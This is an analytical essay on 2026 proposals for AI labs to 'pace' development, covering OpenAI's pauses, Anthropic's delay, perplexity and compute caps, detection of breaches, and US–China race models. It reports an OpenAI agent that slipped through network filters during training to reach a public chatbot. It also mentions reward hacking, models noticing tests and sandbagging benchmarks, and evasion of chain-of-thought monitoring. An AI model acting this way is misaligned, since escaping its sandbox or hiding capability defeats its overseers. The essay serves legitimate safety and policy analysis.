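On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a federal law that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. Hours later, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed a capability cap, under which labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit as safeguards improve. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*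 (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, adds that OpenAI gave the government no role.

Over these six months the proposals became more detailed and less drastic. In June Anthropic wanted a way to pause, and by November its chief executive was arguing against pausing. The labs had settled on the word "pacing", which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls more anodyne. A promise to pace is also harder to break than a promise to pause, because any speed below the maximum counts as pacing.

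### OpenAI's summer pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let work resume piece by piece. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had gone further and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

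OpenAI said it paused development because of the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Fortune (2026) reports that those rules committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never paused development over safety before.

Agreements between labs would probably need fixed triggers, so it matters whether a rule that OpenAI had written in advance made it stop. The formal finding that Astra might be Critical probably did not start the pause. OpenAI reached that finding on 7 August, but its wording suggests that the two-week pause was over by 18 August and so had begun by 4 August. The rule may have lengthened the pause, or OpenAI may have acted on early test results. OpenAI was also rewriting the rules by the time it announced the pause, so a company can change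 a trigger of this kind once it becomes inconvenient.

It is hard to judge how much the summer pause set OpenAI back. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Yet Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August. Experiments vary in size, so the largest runs may have slowed while small ones multiplied.

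OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the company then revealed a stronger, unreleased model, which had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The pause may have delayed Astra's release, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building a better model.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a global way to pause. The two positions are consistent if it wanted a pause only when everyone joined, or thought its own models were safer. But OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that stopping first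 would not lead its closest rival to stop too.

### The September pause and a shelved model

The new safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task that was supposed to limit it to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident as insufficient.

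This pause covered much more than the summer one. But it lasted 11 days at most, since it ended on 1 October according to OpenAI's November account of its safety work, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", which is plausible, though they have an interest in saying so and outsiders can't check it. There is no public sign that another lab slowed down in response. Rivals had little reason to, since OpenAI was repairing a fault in its own systems and would restart as soon as the repair was done.

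On 28 September, during the pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. Shelving a nearly finished product probably cost OpenAI more than a short pause in training, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably lost only a month or two of sales.

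A lab can also withhold a model without slowing development. It loses revenue but can still use the model, or what it learned from building it, to develop the next one. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, the danger comes entirely from development. By that standard, shelving the release made the race less profitable for OpenAI but did not slow it much.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a lab slowing down when nothing had gone wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. Anthropic wants to use the six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

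Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It has held back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. This delay slows the loop in which AI builds better AI, but only by two weeks per model.

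Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in his September essay he hoped for an extra year or two, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which allows a rough estimate of the delay's cost. If better models caused all of that growth, and the delay set it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. If better models caused a quarter of the growth, the loss would be about 4%. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because revenue grew that quickly while Anthropic's models were losing ground to OpenAI's.

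A less flattering interpretation of the announcement's timing is that Anthropic may well have been considering the delay while it was selling shares. It listed its shares on 19 November and revealed the delay 11 days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026), and pretraining was due to start that month. On the other hand, Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus as ruling out most pacing by Anthropic alone, and it then did some anyway. Anthropic had also just completed a record share sale, which fits the cartel evidence that financially secure companies are better at restraint.

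It is too early to tell whether rivals will respond to Amodei's announcement. The day before it, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. OpenAI's essay proposed limits for everyone, and there is no sign so far of a matching delay.

### Evaluators and the White House Accord

One proposal, to embed evaluators in AI companies, did spread from lab to lab. Anthropic committed to it on 12 September, Altman promised within days to match it, and evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November. They have the same access as employees, including badges and company laptops, so they can watch training as well as test finished models.

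Rivals found the idea of using evaluators easy to copy, perhaps because evaluators don't slow anything down themselves. But they could shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. They would help only if they could tell outsiders what they saw, and Amodei's plan does have them check whether a lab keeps its commitments and report incidents.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments and the broadest agreement of the year. Reuters reported in December that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

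None of those dated steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. Three weeks before the signing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had explained the administration's view that the United States could not pause because China would not. The administration was willing to have the labs inspected but not slowed. Still, the Accord includes companies that are not known to have paused anything in 2026, and having auditors at all the companies would make a later agreement on speed easier to check. In early December, it was still unknown whether the companies would meet even these deadlines.

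### The charge that pacing is self-serving

Like Sacks, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, is suspicious of the labs' motives. It argues that a company that is behind can never catch up if everyone slows down, and that audits and mandatory standards entrench the leaders' position in law. It also says Pachocki's essay contradicts itself by defending OpenAI's efforts to stay at the frontier while asking everyone to slow down, and that only the first can be carried out in practice.

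The argument that a slowdown keeps rivals from catching up is right for some kinds of slowdown but not others. If every lab has to develop at the same reduced speed, the gaps between them stay the same and the leader keeps its place. Under a cap, the leader has to wait at the limit while the others catch up. This criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's speed limits than to the cap that Altman and Brockman proposed. The effect on competition also depends on who has to comply. Audits cost a small lab a larger share of its revenue than they cost OpenAI, but a rule that applied only to the most capable models would fall mainly on the companies asking for it.

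Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and supported four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want good auditors to exist without wanting a law that forces it to hire them. Support for a rule that OpenAI currently fails to meet would be better evidence of its intentions.

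Altman also attributed the postponement of OpenAI's stock market listing to its safety work. But in August his finance chief had already pointed staff towards a 2027 listing. Safety may have been one reason for waiting, but probably not the only one.

Companies can also ask for mild rules to avoid harsh ones. The September essays appeared less than two months before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

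Self-interest does not fully explain what the companies did. OpenAI's summer pause came before the political pressure peaked, and shelving a flagship model is an expensive way to influence Congress. Some people inside the labs are also afraid of AI. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Neither statement helps Anthropic sell anything or win lenient rules. They are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what executives want, but those researchers are hard to replace, and a lab that ignored them would risk losing more.

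### What kind of contest does this look like?

The war-of-attrition model fits the companies' fundraising better than their public statements. No lab left the race in 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept raising or planning to raise huge sums. But a company trying to outlast its rivals should want to look as if it will never quit, and it gains nothing by telling them it would rather go slower. Under the model, Anthropic's listing should also have made OpenAI more willing to leave the race, but there is no sign that it did. OpenAI proposed shared limits 11 days after the listing, but it had been asking for common standards since September.

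These slowdowns are a weak test of the war-of-attrition model, because all of them were pauses or delays. A lab that stops for 11 days keeps its staff, its customers and its place at the frontier, so it never faces the exit loss that the model assumes will keep it competing. Still, the claim that "no lab can slow down alone" is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for a few weeks and survived.

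The leaders' statements fit a coordination problem. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI aims its research at self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that he does not think greatly accelerating research is the right choice for the field as a whole. Like the Davos remarks, this fits both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. But a coordination problem does not easily explain why so little happened after 12 September, when the heads of four leading labs publicly agreed on the direction in a single day. If they had only needed confidence that the others also wanted to slow down, that agreement should have given them a good deal of it.

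The companies may have agreed only on the word "pacing". Nobody had said how much to slow down, when to start, or how the others would know. Another possibility is that the leaders disagree about the danger, and some endorsed pacing because it committed them to nothing. We would expect the same eleven weeks of essays under either explanation, so we can't tell from the record which is correct.

A desire for favourable rules explains the timing of the statements and the preference for audits over speed limits in the Accord. It does not easily explain why Anthropic did what Sacks had demanded and delayed training, if only for six weeks. A company that only wanted regulation could have published the same essay and started training on schedule.

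Overall, the companies' actions look more like responses to their own problems than strategic moves against rivals. OpenAI slowed down when its agents escaped or a model failed its tests, and resumed once it had fixed the problem. Only Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, so what Anthropic does in January will be more informative than anything that happened in 2026. If it starts training on schedule while its rivals carry on, that will be weak evidence, because a lab would do the same in a war of attrition, in a stag hunt where nobody followed, or if six weeks had been enough. If it delays longer and no rival joins in, that would be much harder to reconcile with the view that falling behind is fatal.

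## Measuring a limit and detecting a breach

To cap capability, labs need a metric they can all measure and a way to detect when one of them exceeds the limit. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the same measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

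### How perplexity works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a test text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to each actual token, so here it is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or 1.39. Perplexity is e to that power, which is 4. A model that gave four tokens equal probability at each step, with the actual token among them, would have the same perplexity.

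Lower log-perplexity scores are better. Researchers also call the measure "pretraining loss" because they take it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and from GPT-3.5 onwards has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The abilities listed for each level in the table come from 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

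| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Advanced hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that models get their intelligence from learning to predict text and that other training methods mostly harness it, so surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would cover dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He wants labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's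 chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be. But he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, as quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

Labs might reach that range very soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate may not last, though. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once.

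*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also lists four problems that Pachocki named with his own proposal. Perplexity scores are hard to compare across labs. They don't correspond to any practical task, so a regulator can't tell from a score whether a model can break into a bank. They miss progress made after pretraining. Some of any text is unpredictable, so there is a floor below which scores can't fall, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score might mean a big jump in ability.

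The first problem arises partly because labs split text into tokens differently. If two equally good models read the same passage and the −ln p values total 7.6 for each, a model that splits the passage into 10 tokens averages 0.76 per token, while one that splits it into 12 averages 0.63. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. But each lab also tests on its own private code, and a shared test would work only if somebody kept its text out of every lab's training data.

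### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his figures, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

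| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, with three versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 on nearly identical losses.

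OpenAI's curve suggests how much progress a perplexity limit could miss over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later. If labs had agreed in 2023 to a perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of the progress that OpenAI made by late 2025.

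Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models that anyone can download improve when perplexity is held fixed. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on a general capability index from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52%, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%, so a perplexity cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The cap might slow progress less than that, because labs would put more effort into whatever it still allowed. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs.

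Ivanov's data do help answer another objection. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that OpenAI's scores might have improved because newer models train on more code, which is what OpenAI tests them on. Ivanov got much the same result with ordinary web text as with code.

The second drawback is that labs can manipulate the score. A model that gives zero probability to a token that then appears has infinite perplexity, so a lab could make a very capable model look weak by preventing it from ever producing the letter Z. An inspector would notice that, but would find it harder to object to the choices Kaplan has in mind, such as how a lab organises its training or formats the test, since labs make them for ordinary reasons too. Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a definite number.

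The third drawback Kaplan raises is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief). A model trained on rewards can learn to get them by cheating. Lorica adds that labs could also use the wait to find better training methods, which might cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit rose.

But better pretraining may also make models harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. A cap would probably leave labs with models that are easier to monitor but more strongly trained to chase rewards. It is unclear whether that would be safer overall.

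Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research, rather than rely on loss alone. Labs would find it difficult to game all of these at once, but also difficult to agree on them, since each lab would prefer the measure on which it was furthest below the limit.

### Compute, benchmarks and release dates

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much easier to measure than ability, but labs need less of it every year to reach the same ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much less by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency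 rose about 44-fold, nearly doubling every year. A compute limit would then have to fall by almost half each year just to hold ability constant. The study's models were far smaller than frontier models and its tests were easy, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

A limit could instead apply to the share of computing power that a lab spends on capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%, compared with 64% in their example of a lab without a cap. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If a lab cut its share from 64% to 15% while its total computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would return to its original amount of capability research after 13 months. The cap would have to keep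 tightening to extend the delay.

Labs would also argue about what counts as research. For example, a lab can train on conversations with its customers, so some of the computing power it uses to serve them also improves its models.

Benchmark scores include the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity leaves out, but different benchmarks can show different trends. The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in only three. The fourth gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Whether a lab is over the limit could therefore depend on which benchmark is used. A lab could also train a model to do badly on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. Finally, a lab learns a model's final benchmark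 scores only when the model is finished, whereas it can watch loss during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit.

Anyone can check a release date, so a minimum interval between releases would be the easiest rule to enforce. It would also do the least to slow development, because labs could keep building models and using them internally. The AI Futures Project defines pacing by when labs develop a given level of capability, so a limit on releases isn't pacing under its definition. Such a limit might even make cheating more tempting, since rivals would wait longer to see each other's best models.

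### How long a lab could hide a model

A lab that relied on its rivals' public releases might learn of a breach about half a year late. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to the commenter gw, and labs then use new models internally before releasing them. The commenter guesses that the unreleased model OpenAI revealed in early September was GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, or a model built on the same pretraining. If so, OpenAI had the model, or a close relative of it, at least two months before the public did. By November, OpenAI also had a better internal model, which appears on its perplexity chart with a lower score than GPT-6.2.

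OpenAI's trend since February implies a fall of 0.078 in six months, more than the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. A lab could start below the limit and pass all the way through the range that worries Pachocki before a rival saw any sign of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of reversible slowdowns, a detection lag that long can break an agreement if the danger is only just large enough for labs to prefer pacing.

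The gap at Anthropic may be smaller. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that, on a METR chart of Anthropic's models, two undisclosed models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public ones with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. This is one reader's inference from a chart with most of the details removed, and Anthropic had no limit to evade. A lab breaching a limit would presumably hide its best model for longer.

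Employees could shorten the lag in detecting a breach. Some who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition might report a secret training run within days. But a lab could restrict such a run to a small team, and rivals could hardly base an agreement on the hope that someone would leak it.

### What inspectors, records and chips could reveal

The table gives rough guesses at how quickly different tools could inform rivals. Nobody has yet tried any of these tools on an agreement between labs.

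| Tool | What rivals could learn | Likely detection lag |
|---|---|---|
| Public releases | That a lab broke a limit some time ago | About six months |
| Outside audits of safety controls | Whether a lab follows its safety procedures | Months |
| Audited compute records | Whether a lab has stopped large training runs, or is keeping to a compute limit | One reporting period, plus the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a lab has stopped, is keeping to a limit, or follows its procedures | Days to weeks |
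| Verification built into chips | Whether registered chips have stopped training, or are keeping to a compute limit | Possibly days, once installed |

Audits of safety controls are the least useful check on a slowdown. A lab can pass one while developing at full speed, so a clean audit gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

Evaluators embedded in a lab could see the most. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power. An evaluator who could see the training logs would probably notice a forbidden run within days.

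An agreement, however, depends on when rivals find out, and a lab has good reasons not to let evaluators tell rivals everything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

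Rivals might not need to see the evidence if the limit were simple enough. An evaluator could state every week that a lab has not trained a model past an agreed score, and would reveal almost no secrets by doing so. Rivals would find it much harder to trust a judgement about how much AI is speeding up research. This is a reason to base the limit on perplexity or compute rather than the broader mixture of measures that Kaplan prefers, even though the mixture would describe the danger better.

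Compute records would reveal a breach more slowly. Larsen and Dean want labs to regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor to check the figures. If reports came every three months, a lab could start a training run just after one and have nearly finished it by the next. Monthly reports would catch the run much earlier. The records could also show that a lab had stopped large training runs, but they could not reveal a new method that got more ability from the same computing power.

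The suppliers' records would be a useful check. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns a competing lab, so at least one rival would know immediately if Anthropic gave notice on that contract. A lab that wanted to prove it was leaving for good could cancel its contracts publicly, which would be more convincing than a statement from its chief executive.

Hardware could reduce the need to trust either labs or inspectors. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with an added processor that lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. In principle, such chips could report a forbidden training run while it was under way or block it from starting.

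Rivals would first have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that distrustful countries design the chips together, place inspectors in the factories, and physically test about one in a thousand finished devices. If somebody slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 altered chips, but less than 10% with 100. The tests are therefore better at preventing a large secret training run than a small theft, and a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a finished model.

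None of this would be ready for an agreement in early 2027. Labs already use enormous numbers of chips without such processors, and Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would have to register those chips and the data centres that hold them. Until then, verifying a chip would reveal only what that chip was doing, and a lab could run a secret project on others.

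## Rivals outside the agreement

Even inspecting every lab that signed an agreement would not show what other labs were doing. Companies outside the vitamin B6 cartel broke it within about three years, and frontier AI has several kinds of outsider: Chinese companies, developers who let anyone download their models, and start-ups that may not exist yet.

### When a leader and a follower would both pause

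*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In this model, a country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause than one that is ahead. Two of the paper's seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

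A side that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which costs both sides C. A winner that paused runs no such risk. If both sides make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is technological uncertainty, which makes a lead count for less. A side that pauses while the other races gives up 0.15 of capability, in the same units as the lead.

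Suppose Δ and σ are both 0.1 and W is 1, so the loser gets nothing. The leader wins 73% of the time if both race or both pause. If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 27% to 62%. Pausing alongside the leader is therefore worth 0.27 to the follower, and racing alone is worth 0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The follower joins a pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least about 2.79 times as bad as victory is good (C ≥ 2.79).

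In general, with B = 0.15/σ, the follower joins a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P / 0.15 − 1

and pauses even while the leader races if

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)P / 0.15 − 1

The leader's thresholds have 1 − P in place of P. The table gives all four thresholds for the example and for a lead twice as large.

| Lowest C at which a side pauses | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 0.39 | Any |
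| Follower, if the leader pauses | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| Leader, if the follower races | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| Follower, if the leader races | 13.42 | 16.38 |

With the smaller lead, both sides race if C is below 2.79. Between 2.79 and 4.31 they are in a stag hunt. Above 4.31 the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then pauses too. The earlier stag hunt example, in which winning was worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90, has a C of 4 on this scale. With the larger lead, the leader pauses and the follower races if C is between 1.35 and 3.56. Critics of a US slowdown fear this outcome, which in the model happens only when the lead is fairly long.

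Nobody has measured C for any government, and the model assumes that both sides agree on it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, polls and President Biden's 2023 AI safety order, but President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The size of the prize, W, also matters. If the loser shares in enough of the benefits to reduce W from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold drops from 2.79 to 1.65, so offering China a share might be easier than convincing it of the danger.

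In the model, one side always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to a ban. Each side also chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks its word.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

In the model, a leader that pauses alone remains the favourite if its lead exceeds the 0.15 it loses by pausing. Amodei made much the same claim about real labs in September. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states (quoted by Berkowitz). If US labs slow by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he adds that those projects would take alignment risks that US companies are preventing, and could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong.

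The claim implies that the size of the US lead limits how much US labs can delay in total before rivals catch up. Suppose US labs are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead lasts a year, in which US labs make six months of progress, so they gain six months for safety work. If they slow by only a quarter, the lead lasts two years, but the delay is still six months.

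This arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if US labs slowed down. They distinguish the progress Chinese labs make on their own from the progress that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, or training on the output of American models. If half of Chinese progress came from new American work, Chinese labs would slow down too, and a six-month lead would allow a year of delay.

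Computing power might stretch the budget further. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is about nine times China's AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading US lab has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which by Parrack's estimate makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The US lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own computing power. If it used only 15% of that power for research, the cap Larsen and Dean proposed, the same figures imply that it would be about 10% slower than a Chinese lab using 64%, and that a six-month lead would last around five years.

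If US labs did research nearly twice as fast as their rivals, as Parrack estimates, their lead should be growing by most of a year every year, but published estimates don't show that. Either rivals make up the difference by copying, or the US advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks.

### How long is the lead?

Some estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI compare benchmark scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence used LiveBench, a ranking of language models, and the state-owned newspaper China Daily gave a later figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Others give the gap in months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, looked at how long ago the top closed models reached the cybersecurity score of today's best open-weight model. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and many of the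 leading ones are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, cites recent market data, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, considers how the gap may change.

| Date | Comparison | Chinese or open-weight models behind by |
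|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Frontier models (Graylin) | 2–3 months, once 12–14 |
| June 2026 | LiveBench scores (Bloomberg Intelligence) | 6%, compared with 10–15% over the previous year |
| October 2026 | Performance of top models (China Daily) | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity, open-weight against closed models (Mantell and Stewart) | 6–7 months |
| November 2026 | Possible future gap (Ahmed) | Up to 9 months |
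| Undated | Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla) | 4 months |

The percentages probably make the gap look too small, because strong models score similarly on tests that are easy for most of them. In July, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

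Four to seven months seems a reasonable guess for the US lead in publicly available models. The lead could be longer if US labs keep their best models unreleased for longer than Chinese labs do. But even seven months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. By his rule, US labs could not slow down that much unless Chinese labs slowed down too or the lead grew.

### Would slowing down give the lead away?

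Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Sacks, who dared the labs to slow down, fear that rivals without the same qualms will catch up. This worry is serious partly because nobody can measure the lead precisely. If a Chinese lab secretly overtook the American labs, they might not know until it released the model, and by then they would have slowed for too long.

Anthropic's answer is to lengthen the US lead over China. In a policy paper in May, it called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urged the United States not to squander its advantage. According to an analysis cited in that paper and reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Huawei has 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating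 with China about safety.

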